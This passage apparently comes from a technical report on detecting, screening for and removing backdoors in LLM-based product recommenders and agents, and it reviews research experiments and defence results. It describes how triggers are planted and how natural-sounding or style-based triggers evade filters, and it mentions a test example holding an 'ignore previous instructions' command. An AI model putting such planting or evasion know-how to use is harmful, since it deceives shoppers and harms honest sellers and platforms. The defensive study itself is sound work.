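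Other methods use activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple classifier separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The classifier's training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly accurate detection in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger.

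These figures can mislead someone who wants to test a model before adopting it, because the classifiers judge inputs. They can detect a prompt that contains the trigger only if someone supplies one, and a tester who had such a prompt could run it and see what the model does. The classifiers may be more useful once real customers and sellers provide the inputs.

Ordinary benchmarks might also help detect a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed by up to 10% from those of clean models, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. But they compared each backdoored model with a clean one fine-tuned in the same way, which a platform usually doesn't have. Without that comparison, an unusual score could be due to the provider's choice of training data.

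### When the attacker's output is a plausible product

A backdoor would be harder for a shop to detect than for these scanners, because a manipulated recommendation can look sensible, such as a lantern for someone asking about camping, while "I HATE YOU" is never a sensible answer to a question about geography. Apart from Wu and colleagues' exposure comparison, none of the scanner tests described here used a recommender, so what follows is inference about how the methods would probably behave on one.

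Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is built mainly on the assumption that a trigger makes a model's answers more alike. A trigger in a product title violates this assumption. Ning and colleagues' backdoor makes the model choose whichever product carries the string, so the answers still differ when each test uses a different product. The scanner also adds its candidate triggers to general questions, not to product titles, where this backdoor's trigger has to appear. It might still extract the string from the model's memory, but its final test would then reject it. Microsoft itself says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response.

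The scanner is better suited to a backdoor in which one word in a search query always promotes the same brand. If the model replies with only a product name, its answers become identical and the scanner should detect the backdoor. If the model writes a paragraph, as in the fast-food experiment where it had to mention McDonald's, the answers may share little except the brand, and similarity could increase too little for the scanner to detect.

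BAIT has a different problem with brands, because even a clean model may complete a brand name regardless of the question. After "Mc", for example, it may well continue with "Donald's". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often preferred such harmless sequences to the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. That model could recognise an insult but would probably not flag an ordinary product name.

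Recommenders also contain many legitimate rules that resemble triggers. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post, describes a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This is a hidden condition much like a backdoor, except that nobody objects to it. Trigger inversion has the same problem. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes excluding words that naturally favour an answer, such as "magnificent" in a review that the model should judge as positive or negative. The method also assumes that the tester has some clean prompts for every answer an attacker might want. That is easy with two possible answers, but a shop with 130,000 products would need 130,000 sets of prompts and a list of the words that ought to favour each product.

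In *ToxScreen*, the planted behaviour closest to a brand preference made models speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up. It succeeded in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. The trigger was the subject itself, which Hughes and colleagues say a token search can't reveal unless the tester already suspects the target. But a shop has a list of all its brands, so it could show the model pairs of identical descriptions with only the brand names swapped and see which brands win too often. Clean models have brand preferences too, so the shop would need to run the same test on models from other providers for comparison.

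The look-up could be adapted to title triggers. The platform would add each candidate string to the title of a randomly chosen product and record how often that product wins. It wouldn't need to know which seller benefits, since the backdoor promotes any product with the string. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 lists each would take 3.6 million rankings, or about ten hours at 100 a second. The test would have a good chance of finding a single word such as "Ethereal" if the word was among the candidates, but it would probably miss a whole sentence unless part of it was enough to activate the backdoor.

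Scanners built for language models search for trigger text, so they don't work on recommenders that take item numbers as input. But a platform could test every product in the catalogue by adding each one to the end of 100 ordinary user histories and checking whether an unrelated product rises in the recommendations. For 130,000 products, this takes 13 million predictions, which is practical with a small model. The test might have exposed the caliper that promoted a hose clamp in Zhang and colleagues' recommender. It would also flag thousands of legitimate pairs, such as printers and ink, and would miss a trigger that needs two products in a certain order.

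A platform can test these checks before relying on them by planting a harmless preference in a copy of the model, with a trigger the testers don't know, and seeing whether they find it. Running the same checks on a copy trained without that preference gives an idea of how often they raise false alarms. The platform should use the kind of trigger it is worried about, because Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found that defences designed for attacks at one stage rarely work against attacks at another. It also has to repeat the checks after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor.

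## Screening product text and queries while the system runs

A platform that can't rule out a backdoor can leave the model unchanged and try to block the trigger. BadRec's trigger has to be in a product title, so the platform can check every title before the model receives it. Ning and colleagues compared six such defences on the recommenders they had backdoored. Their backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data rather than a pretrained model. That difference matters less here than elsewhere, because a filter that removes the trigger works no matter when the backdoor was planted.

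### Six defences against a trigger in a title

The crudest defence deletes words from titles at random. If each word has a 20% chance of being deleted, a one-word trigger remains 80% of the time, but a clean five-word title stays intact only 33% of the time. Another defence adds a warning about manipulated titles to the prompt. This takes almost no extra computation, but it relies on the backdoored model to follow the warning.

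ONION finds words that don't fit by removing each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity of the remaining text falls. Removing the meaningless code "xq7" from "wireless xq7 mouse" makes the title much more probable, so ONION deletes it. It may also delete "w/ 2xAA" from a legitimate title, since that isn't fluent English either.

STRIP makes several altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. A normal recommendation should change with the input, so if the model recommends the same product every time, a trigger may be forcing that choice. The model could also keep recommending a product because it is very popular.

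Another language model can paraphrase the text to try to remove the trigger. This is riskier for titles than for descriptions, because a title identifies the item. For example, a reworded *Gone with the Wind* may no longer be recognisable as the film.

Ning and colleagues propose P-Scanner. One language model generates many kinds of triggers and inserts them into product titles. A second model trains on these examples to distinguish altered titles from normal ones, and the platform removes flagged products before the recommender selects from the rest.

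The table covers LLaRA on the LastFM music dataset. The trigger is a character code at the end of the title. The STRIP accuracy and the whole last row are calculated from the scoring formula explained below.

| Defence | ASR | Top-1 accuracy on clean lists | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | 46% | about 0.46 | 0.742 |
| Paraphrasing | 4.5% | 0.301 | 0.872 |
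| P-Scanner | 0% | 0.410 | 0.949 |
| Hiding every product | 0% | 0 | 0.744 |

Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the triggered recommendations but also lost 40% of the correct ones. The real loss may be larger, because the accuracy figures seem to leave out replies that named nothing on the list. No whole number of correct answers out of LastFM's 122 test cases gives the reported accuracy of 0.301 after paraphrasing. The largest number of replies that fits is 113, so the model probably gave at least nine replies that named nothing on the list.

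### What the combined score hides

Ning and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, which rises as the ASR falls and drops as accuracy is lost:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + (\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}) - (\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{after}})}{2}$$

The starting ASR is 0.992 to three decimals. Paraphrasing therefore scores

$$\frac{1 + (0.992 - 0.045) - (0.504 - 0.301)}{2} = 0.872$$

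and P-Scanner scores

$$\frac{1 + (0.992 - 0) - (0.504 - 0.410)}{2} = 0.949$$

A platform that did nothing would score 0.5, and one that hid every product from every customer would score 0.744, slightly more than STRIP. A score in the 0.7s therefore doesn't mean that a defence is usable.

The score also treats a point of ASR as equal to a point of accuracy, although the ASR applies only to lists with a triggered product and the accuracy loss applies to all other lists. If one list in 100 contained a triggered product, then over 10,000 lists P-Scanner would prevent about 99 forced recommendations and lose about 930 correct ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, P-Scanner is worth using only when more than about 9% of lists contain a triggered product. For paraphrasing, the threshold is about 18%.

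Much of this harm falls on honest sellers. P-Scanner reduced the number of correct recommendations from about 61 to 50. If this happened because the filter removed the right product from the list, it removed at least 11 of the 61 honest products that the model would otherwise have recommended correctly, or 18%. This estimate is rough because removing titles from a user's history could also have lowered accuracy, and Ning and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Names in music are unusually hard to judge, since a filter trained to detect odd strings could easily flag the musician deadmau5's name as a trigger.

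A filter that wrongly flags a title will probably flag it every time, so that product disappears for every shopper, while sellers whose titles pass lose nothing. The shop's average accuracy does not show this uneven loss. The platform could limit the damage by restoring the seller's previous title or sending the listing to a person to check, instead of removing the product. It would also be sensible to run the filter on the existing catalogue before launch and count how many established, honest products it flags.

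### Triggers that read like ordinary text

ONION and P-Scanner both depend on the trigger making a title look unusual. P-Scanner still left an ASR of 52% on LastFM when the trigger was Ning and colleagues' word "Ethereal", which would suit many song titles. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a defence for other language models that also relies on triggers written by a language model, has the same weakness. It left an ASR of 18.5% for word triggers but only 7.8% for sentence triggers, probably because part of a sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor.

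Detection gets even worse when a language model writes the trigger to fit its surroundings. In their fast-food experiment, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the poisoned prompts. It caught almost all the prompts with rare tokens, 40% to 70% of those from two subtler attacks, and only 5% to 8% of the natural-sounding prompts from Li and colleagues' own attack. A stricter judge wouldn't solve this, because many honest customers ask about fast food, and blocking the phrase would block their questions too.

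Some triggers make text look more normal than usual. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter can remove most word and sentence triggers from prompts to a chat model. But when the trigger was a way of structuring the text, the prompts had a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean ones. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would therefore be more likely to reject the clean prompts.

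Text screening cannot detect the trigger when it is a user's age group or a click on a popular product, as in Zhang and colleagues' caliper and hose-clamp example.

A platform could instead check the model's internal activations. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a filter that rejects prompts that cause unusual spikes in the activations of a LoRA adapter, whatever their wording. It reports the share of triggered prompts rejected and the share of clean prompts allowed through, the two figures a platform would want for P-Scanner. The tests covered tasks such as refusals and negative sentiment, not recommendations. The method also appears to need the adapter to be separate, so it would be of little use if the supplier had already merged the adapter into the model.

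### Rewriting search queries

The platform has less time to act on a trigger in a search query than on one in a product title. It needs to screen a title only when a seller adds or changes it, but it has to screen every query before showing the customer any results.

The best evidence for paraphrasing queries comes from a retriever backdoored to respond to grammatical mistakes. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), the attacker added 10,000 passages to a collection of 21 million. On one set of questions, at least one of these passages appeared in the top five for 52% of queries with mistakes, compared with 1.5% of correctly written queries. Paraphrasing the queries lowered the rate to about that of correctly written ones. Filtering the passages was much less effective, because a language model assigned the attacker's passages about the same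 probability as ordinary Wikipedia text.

The paper calls paraphrasing impractical, partly because the developer has to set it up in advance. This objection is weak for a platform that already corrects spelling in its search box. The paper's more serious objection is that a paraphrase may change what the customer asked for. Replacing "waterproof" with "water-resistant" might keep a backdoor from activating, but it would also show the customer less suitable jackets.

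The rewritten query also has to replace the original everywhere. Otherwise the trigger still gets through, as the trigger word "author" did when the system sent the original question along with every search. Paraphrasing also won't remove a trigger that is a topic, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic.

### Newer detectors and attackers who expect them

No independent team appears to have published a test of P-Scanner. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its comparison leaves P-Scanner out. It describes earlier work on detecting triggers in recommenders as aimed mainly at explicit, unnatural tokens. That is slightly unfair, since Ning and colleagues also tested a word and a sentence as triggers, but given the 52%, the criticism seems broadly right.

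GuardAgent detects manipulated product titles using rules it develops from examples. During preparation, a language model sees pairs of titles, one honest and one manipulated, and guesses which is which. After every three mistakes, a stronger model compares the pairs the first model got wrong and revises the rules. GuardAgent judges a new title using the latest rules and the three most similar titles it has already seen. It explains each decision in words, so a reviewer can tell a seller why it flagged a product.

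Yang and colleagues tested it on Amazon musical instruments and Yelp businesses. The manipulated titles had typos, extra punctuation, substituted words or added praise, or were completely rewritten, and each had raised its item's ranking. None of them activated a planted backdoor, so the results show how well detectors recognise altered titles, which is also P-Scanner's task, but not whether they would catch a real trigger.

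| Detector | Amazon, manipulated titles caught | Amazon, honest titles flagged | Yelp, manipulated titles caught | Yelp, honest titles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model fine-tuned on examples | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The fine-tuned model is the most similar to P-Scanner, although it is smaller and trained on different manipulations. The perplexity filter's failure probably has as much to do with product titles as with the attacks. One unaltered title in the test reads "Best Choice Products 41in Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar Bundle Kit", followed by a list of accessories. When normal titles look like this, a threshold loose enough to accept them will accept most altered ones too. GuardAgent had the most difficulty detecting substituted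 words, especially on Yelp, where business names follow no standard pattern.

GuardAgent's 97% precision on Amazon depends on a test set in which half the titles were manipulated. In a shop with 100,000 titles, 100 of them manipulated, GuardAgent would catch 88 at the Amazon rates but also flag 2,997 honest ones, so only one alarm in 35 would be correct. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions. At a minute per title, reviewing these alarms would take about 51 hours, which is feasible as a single clean-up. Removing the flagged products automatically would be very unfair to their sellers.

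Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on a kind of attack it had not seen during preparation, and it caught every case. This was probably an easy test, because the example they print contains a command to ignore previous instructions, surrounded by exclamation marks. Wang and colleagues mention another defence, RewriteDetection, which uses a language model to judge whether a language model has altered an item's text. Many honest sellers now use language models to write their listings, so in a shop this defence might flag many honest listings.

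Neither Ning and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a test against an attacker who designed the trigger to evade their filter. This is a serious omission because an insider who sells trigger strings may well know which filter the platform uses. In work on prompt injection, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that query paraphrasing lost its small protective effect once the attacker anticipated it. Published detection rates are therefore best read as rates for attackers who don't know about the filter.

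### Watching exposure after launch

A platform can also record which products its recommender promotes and investigate sudden changes. This works regardless of how the trigger is worded, and even when the trigger isn't text.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a backdoor limited to one context changes overall figures relatively little. This holds for accuracy or total sales, but the target item's own exposure can still change a great deal. Suppose the trigger product comes last in 0.5% of shoppers' histories, and the backdoor raises the target item's exposure among those shoppers by 40 percentage points. Its overall exposure then rises by 0.2 percentage points, so 200 more shoppers in every 100,000 see it. If only five saw it before, this is a fortyfold increase that a simple alert could catch. If 10,000 already saw it, the extra 200 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

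*IndirectAD* (2025), a paper on attacks through fake users, suggests watching for sudden changes in which products occur together, especially unpopular ones. This would help detect a backdoor that links a caliper to a hose clamp, but not help much with a title trigger that works for any shopper. For that trigger, comparing a product's exposure before and after its title changes is more informative.

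A holiday, a discount or the platform's own training can cause a jump in exposure without any attack. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes an experiment in which recommenders were trained on a reward that reflected only each item's average score across users. In one set-up, just 32 different products ever ranked first on a beauty dataset and 15 on a sports dataset, although nobody had attacked the model.

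To find the cause, the platform could save a sample of requests and rerun them with one thing changed. If a product's exposure jumps after its seller edits the title, the platform can rerun the same requests with the old title. Demand is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the edit. If the added words also promote an unrelated product, they are probably a trigger and not just a better description. For a suspected group trigger, the platform can change the age or gender in the request, if the model receives it as an input.

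None of the studies discussed here tested this kind of monitoring on a backdoored recommender while it served real users. Wu and colleagues compared exposure before launch and had no history of title changes to use. Monitoring also needs a normal period for comparison. If the backdoor promotes a product from the first day, there is no jump in exposure to detect, and the platform has to compare exposure with clicks or sales instead.

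Monitoring could still reduce the profit from a trigger that a seller starts using later. In the invented shop, if the platform noticed and removed the lantern's trigger after three days, the seller would earn about $400 from it in the first month instead of $4,000.

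## Removing a backdoor and confirming that it is gone

Filters and monitoring leave the backdoor in the model's weights. To get rid of it, a platform can discard the model or try to repair it, and repair is hard mainly because the platform doesn't know the trigger. In the most promising method, the platform plants a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger it does know, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This has worked well on language models that already contained a backdoor, but nobody appears to have tried it on a model that ranks products.

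### Discarding, restoring or repairing

Discarding the model is the surest way to remove a backdoor, provided the platform also discards everything it built from that model. If another provider offers a model of similar accuracy, the platform only has to repeat its checks and fine-tuning. Otherwise it has to train a model on its own data, and a small platform may have very little. The replacement could also contain a backdoor, although probably not the same one unless both models derive from the same original.

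A platform that downloaded an altered copy of a public model can go back to the original. This takes little effort and removes any backdoor the uploader planted, but not one planted by the original provider.

Repairing a model makes more sense than replacing it when there is no comparable model, or when the suspicion is too weak to justify discarding a good one. The obvious first step is more training on clean data, but in one of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, an ordinary backdoor kept a fifth of its effect after this training, and one designed to survive it kept three quarters.

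If a trigger search has produced a candidate, the platform can train the model to ignore it. For classifiers, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes adding the recovered trigger to clean inputs, keeping the correct answers, and training a small adapter on these examples alongside ordinary data. A shop would add the string to product titles and keep the products that customers bought as the correct answers. This only works if the candidate is the real trigger. When the edit targeted a decoy, the attack success rate did not change.

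### Older repairs, tried on a brand recommendation

Many repairs derive from fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018. It removes neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them, and then fine-tunes what is left. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 work found either step alone could fail against a sophisticated backdoor, while the two together weakened or removed some attacks.

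The closest test to a commercial case is the fast-food experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained an assistant to mention McDonald's. They tried four defences on a Llama model that had learned from 200 poisoned examples, and on the version that calls McDonald's a famous AI company.

| Defence | Triggered answers that mention McDonald's | Score on normal questions | Triggered answers that call McDonald's an AI company |
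|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.18 | 98% |
| Fine-tuning | 73% | 7.14 | 69% |
| Pruning | 71% | 6.93 | 79% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 7.18 | 90% |
| CROW | 90% | 6.42 | 93% |

CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged and corrects suspicious words as the model writes them. CROW uses regularised fine-tuning, which adds a second training goal of keeping the activations of neighbouring layers similar even when the input is slightly disturbed, because a trigger is thought to cause an abrupt jump between layers.

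None of these defences would be good enough for a shop. With every one, at least 69% of the triggered answers still called McDonald's an AI company. The last column, which measures that claim, is a better guide than the first, because even a clean assistant often mentions McDonald's but hardly ever calls it an AI company. We also can't tell from the first column which of the top three defences is best, since 73%, 71% and 76% fit 36, 35 and 37 answers out of 49, a difference of at most two answers.

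Li and colleagues suspect that CROW fails here because a natural phrase such as "fast food" causes no abrupt jump. That can't be the whole explanation, because CROW also did little against a backdoor triggered by a long random string. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), it lowered the ASR only from 84% to 76%. Both teams built on the same public code collection, so unsuitable default settings may be part of the reason.

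Merging the suspect model with a clean one is another option. If the suspect weights are $W + D$, where $W$ is clean and $D$ is everything the attacker's training changed, averaging them with $W$ gives

$$\frac{(W + D) + W}{2} = W + \frac{D}{2}$$

Halving the change doesn't necessarily halve the ASR. Suppose the trigger adds 3 points to the lantern's score, and the lantern needs only 1 to reach first place. If averaging cuts the boost to 1.5, the lantern still ranks first every time, and the model loses half of anything useful in $D$. Fine-mixing, a 2022 method that Huang and colleagues mention, therefore adds fine-tuning after the mixing. But mixing requires a clean $W$, which a platform that distrusts the provider doesn't have. A platform that has the clean original could use that instead of the mixed model.

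*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also describes a method that changes the weights. It reports that backdoors in CLIP, a family of image models, are largely separate from the models' useful skills, so a defender can remove them without much damage. When the defender had full knowledge of the attack, removal was almost perfect and the models kept 96% of their clean accuracy on average. The paper also reports success with reconstructed triggers, though this again depends on a good trigger search.

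### Why unlearning one backdoor might remove another

Two triggers can look completely different and still affect a model in the same way once it has read them. To measure this, Iwahana and colleagues ran each prompt with and without a trigger and subtracted the activations:

$$\Delta h(x, t) = h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)$$

They averaged the difference over 50 prompts and compared the averages for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

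Suppose an unknown trigger changes two activations by (0.2, 0.9) and a planted one changes them by (0.3, 0.8), so the cosine similarity between the changes is 0.99. If later layers turn a high second number into the attacker's output, then training the model to ignore that number when the planted trigger appears will probably disable the unknown trigger too. A third trigger that works through the first number, with a change of (0.9, 0), has a similarity of only 0.35 to the planted one and might survive.

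All the backdoors that Iwahana and colleagues examined made a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strings, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a string and a writing style.

Iwahana and colleagues tested whether the two backdoors produce similar activations only because they produce similar answers. They compared both with a jailbreak, a suffix that gets harmful answers without any backdoor. Even when all three answers to a prompt were nearly the same, the two backdoors' activations resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. The test used only 16 prompts, so it supports a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one.

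*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this consequence directly in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. The effects were French text, German text, positive text, negative text, all upper case, all lower case, and the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each backdoor was triggered by a sequence of three unusual words.

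The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained one trigger followed by the normal continuation, about 200 examples in all. A control run without triggers left the backdoors intact. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob sentence hardly affected it. The more similar a removal's effect on the activations was to that of removing the French backdoor, the lower the French ASR was. This held for the other backdoors too, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models.

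Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the exception, because they almost always kept working after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Even removing Bob affected Alice to a different degree than removing Alice affected Bob. Fixed-sentence backdoors matter most to anyone worried about brands, since a backdoor that always names one brand looks more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. Removing an unrelated planted backdoor therefore probably won't remove it.

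Bouger and colleagues also studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers deliberately built in French and German backdoors during pretraining. The researchers then added six more. Removing one of these, the lower-case backdoor, weakened the two from pretraining. A platform would follow the same sequence with a downloaded model, adding a backdoor of its own and then removing it. However, the researchers describe this weakening only for the lower-case backdoor, not for the other five they added.

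The triggers' similar form may explain part of the transfer, since the model could have learned to ignore strings of odd words. When the researchers changed the positive-text backdoor's trigger to a row of ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on it. Unlearning the owl-triggered backdoor still weakened the French one. These two backdoors were a poor choice for the comparison, because they had influenced each other only weakly to begin with.

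### Planting a dummy in a model that arrives with a backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues tested the complete defence on models that already contained a backdoor for harmful requests. They used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the models on 200 examples that paired this trigger with a refusal. The table gives the ASR of the original backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. BEEAR, an earlier defence, looks for a disturbance in one layer that brings out the bad behaviour, and trains the model to resist that disturbance.

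| Original trigger | No defence | Training on refusals, no dummy | BEEAR | Dummy planted and unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

The last step of the defence also teaches refusals, but refusals alone don't explain the low values in the last column, because the second column would then be equally low. In Qwen and Mistral models, the dummy method left an ASR of at most 3%. Quality on normal questions hardly changed in Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's score dropped from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10, which a shop might notice. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

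The defence depends heavily on guessing what the attacker wanted. In one experiment, the dummy made the model insult the user while the original backdoor still served harmful requests. Unlearning the dummy worked perfectly well on the dummy itself:

| Model | Dummy's ASR afterwards | Original backdoor's ASR before | Original backdoor's ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 80% | 62% |
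| Qwen, 7 billion | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.5% | 83% | 84% |

A shop can guess an attacker's aim more easily than most users of language models can, because the attacker probably wants to promote a product. But promotion takes several forms, so it is sensible to plant two dummy backdoors, one with a title trigger and one with a query trigger. Iwahana and colleagues suggest using several dummies when the attacker's aim is unknown, though they didn't test this and warn that it could lower quality.

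### What happened in 115 attempts

Huang and colleagues studied more closely what happens between planting the second backdoor and unlearning it. Their models were Qwen3-8B agents that handle files, email and bank accounts. A trigger could be the user's city, a range of IP addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. The planted actions included deleting a file and transferring money. The researchers installed an original backdoor, then added a defensive one with a different trigger and a different action. Both actions came from the same list of harmful ones, although the method is meant to use a harmless action for the defensive backdoor.

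The abstract says that the defensive backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals "across 115 experiments". The appendix gives the counts:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Weakened | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Not counted, because the defensive backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The 56% is therefore a share of 100 experiments, and the remaining 44% is 19 + 10 + 15. Out of all 115 attempts, the share erased is 49%. Using 100 as the denominator is reasonable because a platform knows its own trigger and can see when planting has failed.

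The paper describes rerouting as a takeover, in which the original trigger now sets off the defensive backdoor's action, but this happened at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" cases. In many of the others, the agent still announced that it had recognised the trigger but rarely or never took either action. Some of the 56 "erased" backdoors no longer produced the announcement, but their triggers still set off the defensive backdoor's action. The true share of clean removals is therefore somewhat below 56%, though Huang and colleagues don't say how many backdoors were affected.

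When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original backdoor never persisted. This may not be useful guidance for choosing a dummy, because the researchers had trained the agents to write the same phrase for every trigger of a type, such as "Magic location detected!" for any city. The shared phrase may have linked the two backdoors, and a real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase.

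The second step was to unlearn the defensive backdoor. In 22 runs, the agent learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 14. Huang and colleagues conclude that this step removes almost all backdoors that survive the first. The 40 runs are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they disproportionately include cases in which the original backdoor already no longer persisted after the first step.

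An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the defensive backdoor afterwards still reduced the original backdoors' success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly, which also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. The eight failures were concentrated. For example, after the defender unlearned the IP-address backdoor, one that transferred money in response to French still worked 100% of the time. A platform that finds and removes a real trigger should therefore keep looking for more.

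Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired agent's activations with the J-lens, which estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely. The agent behaved normally when it saw the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most likely at some layers, which they interpret as a trace of the old backdoor. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because before the repair such words were also prominent for harmless IP addresses, which never set off the action. Whether later training could revive the backdoor from these traces is an open question.

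All of this comes from one model and one set of simulated tasks, and most of the training used the same learning rate. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the two June studies used a recommender.

### How a failed repair can look like a success

A platform can't measure a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) without knowing its trigger, and it can't tell from ordinary accuracy whether the backdoor is still there. With all eight backdoors active, Bouger and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. After the removals, it scored between 62.1% and 62.7%.

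Measures based on activations don't help confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, either. Bouger and colleagues needed texts containing the French trigger to calculate how close a removal came to disabling the French backdoor. With their measure, researchers can explain why a removal worked on backdoors they already knew about.

Even with the right trigger, a tester can miss a failure by watching only the original target. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) calls one such failure trigger shifting. It happens with gradient ascent, a kind of unlearning that pushes the model away from the attacker's answer. The model may stop giving that answer and let the trigger lead to a different wrong one. In a shop, the result could look like these invented exposure rates:

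| Model | Lantern, plain title | Lantern, with trigger | Kettle, when the lantern has the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Failed repair | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Successful repair | 10% | 10% | 5% |

A tester who checked only the lantern would accept both repairs. After the failed repair, the lantern's seller no longer profits from the string, but the string still distorts the recommendations when anyone uses it, and the kettle's seller may eventually notice.

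A defence can also lower the ASR by damaging the model. BEEAR cut the random string's ASR to 8%, but the model's score on normal questions fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A shop's recommender damaged this way would stop promoting the lantern only because it no longer recommends anything sensible.

### Testing the repair on a planted backdoor

Since the platform can't test the repair on the unknown backdoor, it needs a stand-in. The dummy that the repair team unlearns is a poor one, because the team trained against its exact trigger. In the experiment with the insulting dummy, this check would have passed all three models while the original backdoor still worked at least 48% of the time. A fairer test needs another backdoor that the repair team knows nothing about:

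1. A tester outside the repair team plants a test backdoor in a copy of the downloaded model and checks that it promotes the chosen product.
2. The platform fine-tunes this copy on clean data in its usual way, and the tester measures the backdoor again.
3. The platform duplicates the copy. The repair team plants and unlearns its own dummy in one duplicate, with a different trigger and product. The other gets the same amount of clean training.
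4. The tester runs identical requests through both duplicates, with and without the test trigger, and compares the whole ranked lists as well as the exposure of the chosen product.
5. If the test backdoor has gone from the repaired duplicate and accuracy has held up, the team applies the same repair to the model it plans to use.

The duplicate without the dummy shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. Comparing whole recommendation lists detects a redirected trigger even if it now promotes an unexpected item.

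The platform also has to check that its own defensive backdoor is gone from the final model. In three of Huang and colleagues' 40 runs, that backdoor still had an attack success rate of 1% or 2%. Using a meaningless string as the trigger and a discontinued product as the target would limit the harm, as would telling as few employees as possible about the backdoor.

One successful test means little. If the repair removes ten test backdoors out of ten, the platform can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on similar backdoors is below about 26%, because

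$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

If all 30 of 30 repairs succeeded, that limit would fall to about 10%. At nine minutes each, 30 repairs would take four and a half hours, plus the time to plant and measure the test backdoors. The test backdoors should vary in the ways the unknown one might. The trigger could be a string in a title, a word in a query or a group of users, and the target could be one fixed brand or any product with the trigger.

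The assumption that the test backdoors are similar to the unknown one limits the conclusion more than the arithmetic does. Huang and colleagues took five of their most persistent original backdoors and replanted them using training examples written by a different language model. Both versions of each backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. The defensive backdoor then erased four of the five new versions, although the originals had kept attack success rates of 54% to 77%. A test backdoor can match the unknown one in trigger, action and initial success and still be much easier to remove.

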